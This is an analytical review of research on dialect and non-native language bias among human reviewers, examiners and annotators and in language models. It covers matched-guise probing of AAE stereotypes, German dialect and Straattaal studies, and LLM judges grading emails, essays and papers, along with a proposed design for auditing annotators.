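### Reviewers and speaking examiners

Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, tested whether peer reviewers judge the science and leave the English to the editors, as they are supposed to. They used four real abstracts about language and communication. One Chinese speaker translated the abstracts into Chinese, and another translated them back to produce non-standard English versions. The researchers then corrected any changes to the science and kept the English understandable but clearly non-standard. For example, the non-standard version has "bilingual child" where the standard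 version has "bilingual children".

They planned a Latin square, in which half the reviewers would see abstracts 1 and 3 in non-standard English and abstracts 2 and 4 in standard English, and the other half would see the reverse. Each reviewer would read every abstract once and see both kinds of English. A generous reviewer or a good abstract would then raise the ratings of both guises.

Because of an error in the survey, the second group saw all four abstracts in standard English. Of the 96 people who received a working survey, 43 rated nothing and only 37 finished. In the planned analysis, non-standard English lowered the ratings of scientific quality, but the effect was only just significant (*p* = 0.048). It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the people who had rated every abstract (*p* = 0.18), or when they compared only the two abstracts that had appeared in both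 versions (*p* = 0.21).

Their most informative analysis used the faulty second list as a control. The group that read abstracts 1 and 3 in non-standard English rated them lower than the other two, but the group that read all four in standard English did not. This suggests that the language lowered the ratings, though the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data and call their results inconclusive. They also didn't test whether reviewers understood both versions equally well.

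Hiding authors' names would not solve this problem. According to *Linguistic Bias and the Science Lost in Translation*, an overview from the American Society for Microbiology, concealing authors' identities equalised ratings that had favoured seemingly native speakers. But in other studies, subtle changes in the English led reviewers to think an author was not a native speaker and rate the work lower.

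In speaking tests, researchers have mostly compared types of rater. Carey and Szocs (2024), in *Revisiting raters' accent familiarity in speaking tests*, gave 100 experienced raters recordings of English with a Brazilian or a Papua New Guinean accent. The effect of accent familiarity on comprehensibility ratings depended on whether raters could see the speaker or only hear the voice. An audit of speaking examiners should therefore present speakers as the real test does.

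*The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment (2019)* reports that whether raters were native speakers was the strongest predictor of their scores, and that brief online training greatly reduced the influence of raters' backgrounds and attitudes. The training result comes from raters selected for being unusually harsh or lenient. Such raters tend to score closer to the average on a second attempt even without training, so the training may not account for all of the reduction. Studies like these show which raters are harsher, but without two guises of the same answer, they can't show how much the accent itself lowered the speaker's score.

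### A design for auditing annotators

An audit of a company's annotators could combine the hidden essays of the Georgia study with the Latin square that Politzer-Ahles and colleagues intended. Suppose the annotators rate online comments from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely abusive), and the company wants to know whether they rate comments in AAE more harshly than comments in SAE.

The auditor chooses 80 comments, mostly harmless or borderline, because almost everyone would rate an explicit death threat a 5 whatever the dialect. Writers fluent in both varieties produce four versions of each comment, two in SAE and two in AAE, and other speakers check them. The second version in each guise is the paraphrase control. The auditor then divides the comments into four blocks of 20 and randomly assigns each annotator to one of four lists.

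| Comments | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | List 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | SAE, first | SAE, second | AAE, first | AAE, second |
| 21–40 | SAE, second | AAE, first | AAE, second | SAE, first |
| 41–60 | AAE, first | AAE, second | SAE, first | SAE, second |
| 61–80 | AAE, second | SAE, first | SAE, second | AAE, first |

Each rater rates every comment once, with half the comments in one guise and half in the other, so nobody can recognise a pair. As a positive control, the auditor adds a few comments that include a real threat in some raters' lists but not in others.

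The audit comments should appear among ordinary work, on the same screen and with the same instructions. If one in every 20 comments is an audit comment, an annotator who rates 400 comments a day would finish the audit in four days. If the usual work contains very little AAE, the auditor should spread the items over a longer period, since a sudden run of AAE comments could reveal the audit. The computer should assign the comments, because annotators who can choose their tasks might skip those they find hard to understand.

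For the analysis, the auditor fits a mixed-effects model with terms for the annotator and the comment, and lets the gap vary between annotators and between comments. The same quantities determine how large the audit must be. Suppose the smallest gap worth detecting is 0.2 points, which is what would result if one rating in five rose by a point. Suppose also that a pilot gives these standard deviations: 0.5 for how the gap varies between comments, including accidental differences in wording, 0.3 for how it varies between annotators, and 0.8 for the remaining error. With 80 comments and 64 annotators, the standard error of the gap is:

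√(4 × 0.8² / (80 × 64) + 0.5² / 80 + 0.3² / 64) ≈ 0.071

The 4 appears because each guise receives only half the ratings. The table compares this audit with three alternatives.

| Comments | Annotators | Total ratings | Standard error | Chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 64 | 5,120 | 0.071 | 80% |
| 20 | 256 | 5,120 | 0.116 | 41% |
| 80 | 128 | 10,240 | 0.064 | 88% |
| 160 | 64 | 10,240 | 0.057 | 94% |

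Using 20 comments instead of 80 halves the chance of detecting the gap, even though the number of ratings is the same. Doubling the number of comments also helps more than doubling the number of annotators. Companies may prefer to add annotators, since they already employ them but have to pay someone to write and check the pairs. The auditor should recalculate these figures after a pilot, because they depend on the assumed standard deviations.

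If the 64 annotators showed a gap of less than about 0.08 points in either direction, the auditor could also conclude that the true gap was smaller than 0.2. The audit is much less informative about individuals. Each person rates only 40 comments in each guise, so the 95% interval for one annotator's gap would extend about 0.37 points on either side of the estimate. Someone with no bias could easily appear to have a gap of 0.3.

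### Concealment and disclosure

Annotators who know they are being tested for dialect bias may rate AAE more carefully than usual, so the auditor can't describe the audit fully in advance. But the company can tell all annotators when they start work that it sometimes adds test items to check label quality and the fairness of the process. The Georgia exam already worked this way to some extent. It regularly included essays with known marks to check the raters, who couldn't identify them and lost access to the system if they misjudged too many.

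A fairness audit shouldn't carry that kind of penalty. Individual estimates are too imprecise to justify dismissing anyone or cutting their pay, and people who fear punishment have a reason to look for the test items. The auditor should pay for the extra ratings at the normal rate, withhold individual results from managers and keep the audit comments out of the training data. Someone without a stake in the results, such as a university ethics board, should review the plan. The reviewers should include AAE speakers, because annotators who speak AAE will also read the invented comments and may find a clumsy imitation insulting.

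Afterwards, the auditor should first ask the annotators whether they noticed anything unusual, which would show whether the concealment had worked. The auditor should then tell them what the audit concealed and why, share the overall result and let them withdraw their ratings. Johnson and VanBrackle never contacted their raters because they considered it too intrusive to do so. This spared the raters an uncomfortable message but gave them no say in how the researchers used their work. Disclosure makes the next audit harder to hide, so the company may need to use new comments and wait longer before repeating it.

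Audits of teachers and peer reviewers can also affect people outside the study. An invented essay must not influence real students' marks, for example by shifting a grading curve, and an invented abstract must not take a real researcher's place at a conference. Reviewers are usually unpaid, so each fake submission uses time they volunteered for science. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues recommend working with conference organisers, who could remove the test abstracts before deciding which real ones to accept.

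## Reading attitudes from a model's word probabilities

An auditor can see the probability a language model gives to every possible next word, but only the final mark a teacher gives. The auditor can use these probabilities to look for preferences too weak to change the model's answer. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) calls this method matched guise probing. The article, published in *Nature*, is the final version of the preprint that tested models on both matched and unmatched tweets. It covers twelve versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released between 2019 and 2023, so its results describe models of that period.

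### From a prompt to a score

The researchers put each tweet into an unfinished sentence, such as "A person who says '...' tends to be". They then read off the model's probability that the next word is a trait word such as *lazy*. They repeat this with the other guise in a separate prompt.

Suppose *lazy* has a probability of 0.0020 after the AAE version of a tweet and 0.0016 after the SAE version. The ratio is 1.25, and its natural logarithm is 0.223. For a second tweet the probabilities are 0.0010 and 0.0011, which gives a ratio of 0.91 and a logarithm of −0.095. With logarithms, a doubling in one pair and a halving in another cancel out. The association score is the average over all pairs:

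Association score = average of ln [ P(word after AAE text) / P(word after SAE text) ]

The score for these two tweets is 0.064, so *lazy* is typically about 7% more likely after AAE. A positive score links a word with AAE, and a negative score links it with SAE. Unmatched tweets can't be compared pair by pair, so the researchers add up the probabilities in each dialect and take the logarithm of the ratio of the two sums. The same four numbers would then give ln(0.0030/0.0027) = 0.105, because tweets that give *lazy* a higher probability have more weight.

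Small changes in a prompt can shift the probabilities unpredictably, so Hofmann and colleagues averaged the scores over nine prompts. They used only 37 of the 84 adjectives listed in earlier research on stereotypes, because the method requires each word to be a single token (the unit in which a model processes text) in every model's vocabulary.

Dividing one probability by the other removes the effect of how common a word is, so *kind* doesn't score higher than *musical* just because people write it more often. It also hides how unlikely the word was to begin with, so a rise from 0.000016 to 0.000020 gets the same score as a rise from 0.16 to 0.20.

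A single score can also be misleading because the model may shift probability to words outside the list. For example, all 37 adjectives could become less likely after AAE if slang became more likely. The researchers therefore also calculated *stereotype strength*, the average score of the stereotypical adjectives minus the average score of the others. For GPT-3.5 it was 0.187, which means AAE made the stereotypical adjectives about 21% more likely relative to the rest.

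### Comparison with human stereotypes

In 1933, psychologists asked a hundred college students to choose the five adjectives that best described each of several ethnic groups. Other researchers repeated the exercise in 1951, 1969 and 2012. The 1933, 1951 and 1969 studies are known as the Princeton Trilogy. Hofmann and colleagues compared the students' choices with the adjectives that models linked most strongly to AAE (the covert condition) and to the word *Black* (the overt condition).

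| Source | Five strongest adjectives |
|---|---|
| Students, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| Students, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-2, covert | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-2, overt | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive |
| GPT-4, covert | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |
| GPT-4, overt | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |

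The covert associations most closely resembled the oldest human stereotypes. On a scale where 1 means a model ranks the students' five adjectives first and in the same order, GPT-3.5 scored 0.47 against the 1933 list and 0.23 against the 2012 list, with 0.16 expected by chance. The overt associations were more favourable than the covert ones in every model. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all the top overt adjectives were positive and all the top covert ones were negative, so an auditor who only asked these two models about Black people explicitly would have missed the negative associations.

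The researchers also conclude that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. That comparison is less secure because the students were describing a named group, while the models were responding to dialect. By 2012, many students would also have known which answers were unacceptable. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to show people the same tweets and offer them the same 37 adjectives.

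The adjective scores from matched and unmatched tweets were also less consistent for GPT-3.5 than for the older models. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.83 for GPT-2 and RoBERTa and 0.70 for T5, but only 0.19 for GPT-3.5. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference to words such as *musical* and *artistic*, which GPT-3.5 linked to AAE only in the matched tweets. GPT-3.5's exact ranking of traits therefore depends heavily on the choice of texts.

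### Jobs, convictions and death sentences

The employment test used 84 occupations in place of the adjectives. The occupations most associated with AAE included *cook*, *soldier*, *guard*, *singer* and *comedian*, and those most associated with SAE included *psychologist*, *professor* and *economist*. Each 0.1 increase in an occupation's AAE association score went with a drop of about 0.8 points in prestige, as rated from 1 to 9 in a survey of Americans. The scores explained 19% of the variation in prestige. This evidence comes from the older models, because the scores explained only 2% for GPT-3.5 alone, which was not significant, and GPT-4 did not provide enough probabilities for the analysis.

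The average occupation had a score of −0.046, which Hofmann and colleagues interpret as a lower tendency to associate AAE speakers with any job. But a model that continues "The person is a" with something other than an occupation would produce the same result, so this average is weaker evidence than the differences between occupations.

The other experiments were hypothetical trials. In one, the prompt stated that someone was accused of an unspecified crime, quoted a tweet as the person's statement and ended with "He should be", "She should be" or "They should be". The researchers compared the probabilities of *acquitted* and *convicted*. In the other, the person had committed first-degree murder, and the choice was between *life* and *death*. Overall, the models convicted 68.7% of the AAE speakers and 62.1% of the SAE speakers. They sentenced 27.7% of the AAE speakers and 22.8% of the SAE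 speakers to death.

| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Death sentence, AAE | Death sentence, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | – | – | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

The overall conviction rates are a poor guide to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because these models contributed few of the decisions. The published figures are consistent with about 600 decisions per dialect from each, compared with some 54,000 from GPT-2 and RoBERTa together. The pooled gap between dialects is 6.6 percentage points, but the gap is 18 points in GPT-3.5 and 14.5 in GPT-4. Not every model version penalized AAE. The largest GPT-2 convicted speakers of both dialects at almost the same rate, and the smaller RoBERTa and one version of T5 sentenced more SAE speakers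 than AAE speakers to death.

The researchers divided each word's probability by its probability in the same prompt without a tweet, and counted a case as a "conviction" when *convicted* had a higher ratio than *acquitted*. Suppose a model gives *convicted* a probability of 0.03 and *acquitted* 0.02 after a tweet, but 0.06 and 0.02 without one. The tweet has halved the probability of *convicted* and left *acquitted* unchanged, so the case counts as an acquittal even though *convicted* is still the more likely word. This adjustment makes sense for comparing dialects, but it means that 68.7% doesn't predict how often the models would convict anyone.

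The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, so they gave a model no good reason to convict either speaker. Hofmann and colleagues left out other evidence to isolate the effect of dialect, so the model had little except the language to respond to. In Priest's audit, where the complaints described actual disputes, writing style had much less influence than the facts. The trials show that dialect can affect a verdict, but not how much it would matter in a case with evidence.

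### Model size and human feedback

Larger models showed stronger covert stereotypes on average, even though they had been trained on more AAE text and predicted it better. The size of the increase varied by model family. Stereotype strength rose from 0.118 to 0.166 between the two sizes of RoBERTa and from 0.005 to 0.113 between the smallest and largest T5, but only from 0.087 to 0.089 between the smallest GPT-2 and a version thirteen times larger. GPT-3.5 was the largest model in the comparison and the only one trained on human feedback, so its high score can't be attributed to size alone.

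To isolate the effect of feedback training, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which had none. They averaged the favourability of the top five adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2. In the overt condition, the average rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. (The *Nature* version omits the minus sign, but the reported test statistic fits only the negative value in the preprint.) In the covert condition, it barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03.

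Covert stereotype strength rose from 0.153 to 0.187, but the increase was not significant. With nine prompts per model, the 95% interval for the change runs from roughly −0.03 to +0.10, so feedback may have slightly reduced the stereotypes or increased them by more than half. The comparison also involves only one pair of models. It still shows that overt associations can improve while covert ones remain largely intact.

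### Two other explanations

To test whether the models were biased against dialects in general, Hofmann and colleagues took 226 short stories that Ziems and colleagues had translated into AAE, Appalachian English and Indian English, and measured how strongly each version evoked the 1933 stereotypes of African Americans. The stereotype strength was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, the last not significantly above zero. Similarly, *finna*, an AAE word for "about to", scored 0.070, while *fixin to*, a Southern expression with the same meaning, scored 0.033.

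In these results, the association is stronger for AAE than for the other dialects. The models may still not be neutral towards Indian English, which could evoke stereotypes that a list about African Americans would miss. The models also varied, and RoBERTa's score for Indian English (0.046) was nearly as high as its score for AAE (0.053).

A bias against any departure from SAE does not fully explain the models' stereotyping of AAE. The researchers changed a quarter of the words in the SAE tweets at random, by adding, deleting or replacing letters or whole words. The altered tweets were harder for the models to predict than the AAE ones, yet their stereotype strength was only 0.048, compared with 0.097 for AAE. Difficulty alone therefore can't explain the result, and this is also evidence against applying the fluency principle to these models.

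Still, half of the effect remained. The researchers suggest that random errors sometimes resemble AAE, for example when they delete *is* or the last letter of *going*. That may explain part of the remaining effect, but so could a general penalty for careless-looking text. Random typing errors are also a poor test of whether the models were responding to the greater formality of many SAE translations.

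The single-feature tests are more convincing because the phrases in each pair are very short and differ in almost nothing but that feature, as with "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking".

| Feature | Example | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual *be* | she be drinking | 0.111 |
| *Finna* | she finna help | 0.070 |
| *Been* for *has been* | she been pulling | 0.062 |
| No *is* or *are* | she parking | 0.058 |
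| *Ain't* | she ain't walking | 0.054 |
| *-in* for *-ing* | chattin | 0.049 |
| Habitual *stay* | she stay writing | 0.044 |
| No *-s* on the verb | she sing | 0.013 |
| Invented error | he am going | −0.005 |

Habitual *be* ("she be drinking") made the stereotypical adjectives about 12% more likely relative to the others, while the invented error ("he am going") had no significant effect. If the models were only penalising bad SAE grammar, the invented error should have scored at least as high. The low score for "she sing" also suggests that the models respond to AAE rather than to bad grammar, because learners of English drop the *-s* too, which makes the omission less specific to AAE.

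The single-feature, dialect and noise tests covered only GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. The test that varied the number of AAE features did include GPT-3.5, whose stereotype strength was 0.174 for sentences with at least three features and 0.072 for sentences with one.

### What a probability says about a decision

The effect of a shift in probability depends on how a system uses the model. Suppose an employer's system prompts the model to decide whether to interview an applicant and takes the more likely of *yes* and *no*. If *yes* has a probability of 0.52 for the SAE letter and 0.48 for the AAE one, the applicant gets an interview with the first letter but not the second. A change from 0.0052 to 0.0048 has the same ratio, but the answer is *no* either way. If the system instead ranks applicants by the probability of *yes*, even a small shift can change someone's rank.

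The probability of a chatbot's first word can be a poor guide to its written answer, which is what most people see. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that, on multiple-choice questions, first-word probabilities matched the text answers of instruction-trained models poorly, especially on sensitive topics where a model might refuse. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that text answers also changed less than answers based on first-word probabilities when researchers altered the questions. Matched guise probing uses the kind of sensitive question on which the two measures are likely to differ.

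Newer models can make the ratios even harder to interpret. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned version of the open model Gemma 4 31B gave 99.5% of the probability to a single opening word when answering maths problems. The twentieth most likely word had a probability of about one in three million. Forcing the model to start with less likely words hardly affected whether it solved the problem, but doing the same to the version without instruction tuning lowered accuracy from 70% to 55%. If trait prompts produce similarly lopsided probabilities, an association score may compare two words that the model would almost never write.

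Hofmann and colleagues considered generating written verdicts instead but saw three problems. RoBERTa isn't designed to write text, some models would have refused to answer unless the researchers tricked them, and the explanations models generate often don't reflect how they made their decisions. The first problem has largely disappeared with newer models, but refusals still complicate an audit because they keep a stereotype out of the answer without showing that the model no longer has it.

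### Access to closed models

The method needs probabilities that companies don't always provide. For GPT-4, OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely next words. Hofmann and colleagues therefore restricted the model to the 37 adjectives, read the top five probabilities and divided the remainder equally among the other 32. If the top five totaled 90%, each of the others would get about 0.3%, whatever its true probability. This is adequate for finding the strongest associations but can't rank the rest, so the researchers left GPT-4 out of the comparison with the Princeton studies' rankings. Because the vocabulary was restricted, the scores also describe what GPT-4 does when it has to choose an adjective from the list.

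If an interface gives no probabilities, an auditor could run each prompt repeatedly and count how often each word appears. This is impractical for rare words. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.0020 and 0.0016 in the first example, the auditor would need about 176,000 answers per guise for a single tweet. It is usually more sensible to ask a closed model for a rating or a decision and compare the results between guises.

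### Llama, Mistral and other open models

Open models give auditors full access to the probabilities. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to several versions of Meta's Llama 3 and to Mistral 7B. The trait results differed from the earlier ones. Llama 3 linked both very unfavourable and very favourable traits to AAE and more neutral traits to SAE, while Mistral's pattern was distinctly different. The job results were closer to the original. In the unmatched tweets, almost every model associated less prestigious occupations more strongly with AAE.

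The Llama pattern exposes a weakness in relying on the top five adjectives, since a short list can't show whether a model also links AAE to the most flattering words. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 gave favourable and unfavourable traits similar scores, which made it look more even-handed, but nearly all the scores were negative, meaning that it associated most traits more strongly with SAE. Barnhart and colleagues describe this as a new bias, but it could also mean that the model shifted probability to words outside the list after AAE, which would be weak evidence of its view of the writer.

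The same researchers tested a version of Llama 3.2 that can process images. When they replaced the dialect with photographs of Black and white people, the pattern reversed: the model linked both the very favourable and the very unfavourable traits to white people. As with GPT-4, the overt results did not predict the covert ones, even though neither set was straightforwardly negative.

Probabilities can also show which dialect a model is more likely to continue in. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* split tweets in two and compared the probabilities of an AAE and an SAE ending. All six open models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, tended to give the SAE ending a higher probability even when the beginning was in AAE. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six gave "I'm going to stay in my room" a higher probability than "Imma stay in my room". This tendency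 was strongest with double negatives and similar constructions.

That is a problem for someone who wants help finishing a message in their own voice, but it isn't evidence of a negative attitude towards the writer. SAE is far more common in written text, so a model could favour it without linking AAE to any trait.

### German dialects

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problems with probabilities by using the models' written answers. The researchers took 350 Wikipedia texts in seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. GPT-4o translated the texts into standard German, and a native speaker checked and corrected every translation. The researchers then tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini.

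Each prompt showed two writers, one using dialect and the other standard German. In the association task, the model assigned ten adjectives to the writers, five for a trait such as *uneducated* and five for its opposite. The bias score is the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype, plus the same share for the standard German writer, minus 1. If four-fifths of each writer's adjectives fit, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no pattern, and a score of 1 means every adjective followed the stereotype.

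In the decision task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then, for example, recommended one for work as a psychiatrist and the other for farm work. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on education when it saw only the dialect text, so more than 95% of its recommendations followed the stereotype. Across models, traits and conditions, 117 of 120 results in this task differed significantly from zero.

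These scores measure something different from the differences in probability found for AAE, so the two can't be compared directly, even though these scores look much larger. The model had to divide the adjectives or jobs between two people whose texts differed only in language, so a very slight preference, if consistent, would produce the maximum score. The prompts also made the comparison obvious, whereas a matched-guise experiment conceals it. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) reports that models rate dialect speakers "less favorably", but the scores don't measure the size of the penalty that a single applicant would face.

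The associations also differ in how damaging they are. Linking a Bavarian text with the countryside may partly reflect where people speak the dialect, but that can't justify assigning its writer to farm work. Results were mixed for friendliness, the one favourable trait in the German stereotype. In the association task, 9 of the 14 significant results linked dialect with unfriendliness, but in the decision task the models generally treated dialect speakers as friendlier. Some profiles even described the dialect writers as linguists, which suggests that the models recognised the text as dialect rather than mistaking it for bad German.

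A noise test supports that reading. When Bui and colleagues added noise to half the words in the standard texts, real dialect still produced stronger bias than the noisy texts on every trait except friendliness.

Naming the dialect usually increased the bias further. In the decision task, bias was higher with an explicit label in 88% of the significant comparisons. Kondapally and colleagues likewise found that labels widened the gap between AAE and SAE. The favourable overt results for GPT-4 came from prompts that named a race rather than a dialect, so they don't necessarily conflict with these findings. Developers have trained models not to insult racial groups, but that training may not extend to remarks about how people speak.

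In German, too, larger models usually showed more bias than smaller ones from the same family. They did so in 18 of the 20 significant comparisons of dialect texts in the association task, and in all 22 in the decision task. GPT-5 Mini, the newest model in the study, had the maximum score of 1.0 for linking dialect texts to a lack of education.

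## LLM judges that give grades and scores

Schools and employers act on an LLM judge's scores and rarely see its word probabilities. Three studies from 2026 therefore compared the scores LLM judges gave to different versions of the same emails, student answers and research papers. Non-native phrasing lowered the ratings of the emails and student essays, but did not significantly change the papers' ratings.

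### People and models on the same scales

Orita and colleagues compared LLM judges with human readers by giving both the same Japanese emails and the same questions. The 1,536 human raters were native speakers of Japanese. Each read only one email, so they had no reason to suspect a comparison between native and non-native writing. They were told nothing about the email's writer and rated how far they agreed with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Three statements concerned status (the writer is intelligent, competent, educated), three solidarity (approachable, trustworthy, considerate) and three fluency (fluent, clear, precise).

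Six models answered the same questions. GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are general commercial models, and PLaMo Prime 2.1 is a commercial model specialised in Japanese. Llama 3.1 8B and Swallow 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B adapted to Japanese, are much smaller.

People rated the non-native emails 1.11 points lower on fluency, 0.57 lower on status and 0.49 lower on solidarity. Learners probably do write less fluently, so the fluency gap alone is not evidence of bias. The status gap is harder to defend, since imperfect Japanese is a poor guide to a foreigner's intelligence. Raters did not credit the learners with extra warmth to make up for the lower status ratings, contrary to what complementary stereotyping would predict. The status and solidarity gaps did not differ significantly.

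All six models also gave the non-native emails significantly lower ratings on all three dimensions. GPT-5.4's gap was close to the human readers' on fluency (0.95) and slightly larger than theirs on status (0.62), but only about 0.22 on solidarity. No model matched the human gap on solidarity, though PLaMo came closest at 0.38. The two small models had the smallest gaps overall.

GPT-5.4's status gap was larger than the human one, but its solidarity gap was less than half the human one. The models used a narrower part of the scale than people did, but that can't explain this pattern because it tends to shrink every gap. Orita and colleagues suggest that people feel less warmth towards a writer they take for an outsider, whereas a model reacts mainly to the text. This is plausible, but they did not ask readers where they thought the writer came from. Training that makes chatbots speak kindly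 of people could also shrink the solidarity gap.

The models also rated learners differently depending on their first language. This effect was significant in 17 of 18 tests (six models on three dimensions), but in none of the three tests of human raters. People may still treat learners differently. Only about four people rated each email, and some raters are more generous than others, so their ratings were much noisier than those of a model that gives the same answer every time. One of the human tests also came close to significance (*p* = 0.055).

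The models may have been right to rate the groups differently. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) points out that in a large collection of English test essays, score differences between first-language groups reflect real differences in proficiency. The Japanese emails from each group came from different learners, so a lower rating for one group could reflect weaker writing. An auditor would need to compare learners of equal proficiency to find out whether a model marks them down for their first language.

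The models' explanations did little to explain their status ratings. Five of the six models mentioned language more often, and qualities such as politeness less often, when explaining their ratings of non-native emails. Every model rated the learners as less competent, intelligent and educated, but no more than 11% of any model's explanations referred to the writer's competence. These figures come from an automatic keyword search that nobody checked by hand. Still, an employer who read only the explanations could easily have missed the status gap.

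The study also covers only unusually consistent judges. The researchers dropped Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini because they gave the same email different ratings when shown it again.

A second comparison of people and models concerns Straattaal, a way of speaking Dutch that mixes in words from languages such as Sranan and Moroccan Arabic. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) asked 83 people and seven models to rate Straattaal and standard Dutch on sliders from 0 to 100. The questions named both varieties, so this was a direct survey rather than a matched-guise experiment. People associated Straattaal more strongly than standard Dutch with a migration background (by 45 points) and a low social class (by 36 points). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 gave gaps of about 50 and 45 points on the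 same two questions, while Qwen3 30B associated standard Dutch more strongly with both.

The overall evaluations are harder to compare. People rated Straattaal 44 points more negatively than standard Dutch, and most of the models had much smaller gaps. But a third of the prompts told the model to answer as a Straattaal speaker. Those prompts made every model favour Straattaal, which reduced its average gap.

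The same data show why correlating a model's ratings with people's is a poor test for bias. The correlation was positive for every model and reached 0.94 for GPT-5.1. When Oldenhof and colleagues instead correlated the differences in ratings between the two varieties, the correlations ranged from −0.54 to 0.71. A model can therefore resemble people in its general pattern of ratings and still get the contrast between the varieties wrong.

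They also gave people a sorting task similar to the one that produced high bias scores for German dialects. Forty Dutch speakers assigned six Straattaal words and their six standard equivalents to one of two names, one typical of people with a migration background and one not. On a scale where 1 means every choice follows the stereotype, the speakers scored 0.84. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 with a longer list of words. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, people followed the stereotype perfectly, probably because they noticed the two kinds of word and sorted them accordingly. A rater can therefore score near the maximum by spotting a pattern, without having an extreme attitude.

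### Essays, equations and code

Graders of schoolwork rate the answer rather than the person who wrote it. Jadhav and colleagues wrote 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, and a good answer to each in standard academic English. They made three altered versions of every answer, one with grammar and spelling mistakes, one in informal language and one in non-native phrasing. For example, the non-native version of a mathematics answer includes "2x is becoming 8".

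Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two open models from 2024, marked the 60 originals and 180 altered answers from 1 to 10. The prompt's instructions were to judge only whether the content was correct and not to take off marks for grammar, spelling, style or informal language, but both models still did so in the essays.

| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
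| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six penalties were statistically significant. The smallest was Qwen's average of 0.30 points, from six essays that each lost one point and fourteen that lost none. In mathematics and programming, only one of twelve tests was significant, Qwen's 0.40-point penalty for non-native phrasing in mathematics answers.

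Jadhav and colleagues conclude that the bias grows as marking becomes more subjective. That seems reasonable, since a model can check that *x* = 4 whatever English surrounds the equation but has no such check on the quality of an argument. However, the mathematics results are weak evidence for it because the models gave most of the answers nearly full marks, which creates a ceiling effect. The researchers had marked the answers between 7 and 10, and the models' marks in mathematics had almost no correlation with theirs. If a model gives 10 to an answer that deserves 8, it is missing a real difference in quality, and it may miss the style for the same reason. Including some answers with mistakes in the algebra would have shown whether the models were checking it.

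The programming results are more convincing because the models' marks did correlate with the researchers' (*r* of about 0.48). But 20 answers are too few to rule out a modest penalty in either subject. Llama took an average of 0.35 points off informal mathematics answers, which was not statistically significant. The published effect size implies that the differences had a standard deviation of about 1.35 points, so the marks for a few answers must have changed by several points while most barely changed. The 95% confidence interval for the average penalty runs from about −0.3 to 1.0 points, so these data can't show that Llama marks informal mathematics fairly.

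The 1.90-point penalty on the essays hardly varies from one essay to the next, so it is not due to chance. The quality of the rewrites is a bigger concern than the small sample. The researchers wrote the essays themselves, produced only one rewrite of each kind, had no paraphrase control and report no independent check that the rewrites preserved the arguments. It is easy to put the solution of an equation into slang without losing anything, but changing "most teenagers" to "loads of kids" in an essay makes the claim less precise, and a careful marker might reasonably object. Both models penalised the same change most heavily, but they marked the same rewrites, so a flaw in the rewrites would have affected both.

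### Research papers

Macharla Vasu and colleagues had six LLM judges review 504 machine-learning papers, each rewritten in native and non-native English and in confident and hedged English. No version contained grammatical errors. A judge saw one version at a time, wrote a full review and gave the paper an overall rating from 1 to 10.

The table shows how often each version of a paper scored higher than its counterpart. For the remaining papers, the two versions tied. In the last column, a rating above 4.5 counts as an acceptance.

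| LLM judge | Native higher / non-native higher | Confident higher / hedged higher | Average gap, confident minus hedged | Accepted only when confident / only when hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% / 14% | 20% / 8% | 0.14 | 5.6% / 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% / 21% | 40% / 6% | 0.41 | 21.0% / 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% / 32% | 36% / 27% | 0.22 | 15.1% / 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24% / 19% | 52% / 9% | 0.51 | 0.2% / 0.0% |
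| Qwen3 VL 235B | 19% / 17% | 36% / 10% | 0.31 | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 37% / 34% | 55% / 19% | 0.78 | 19.6% / 7.9% |

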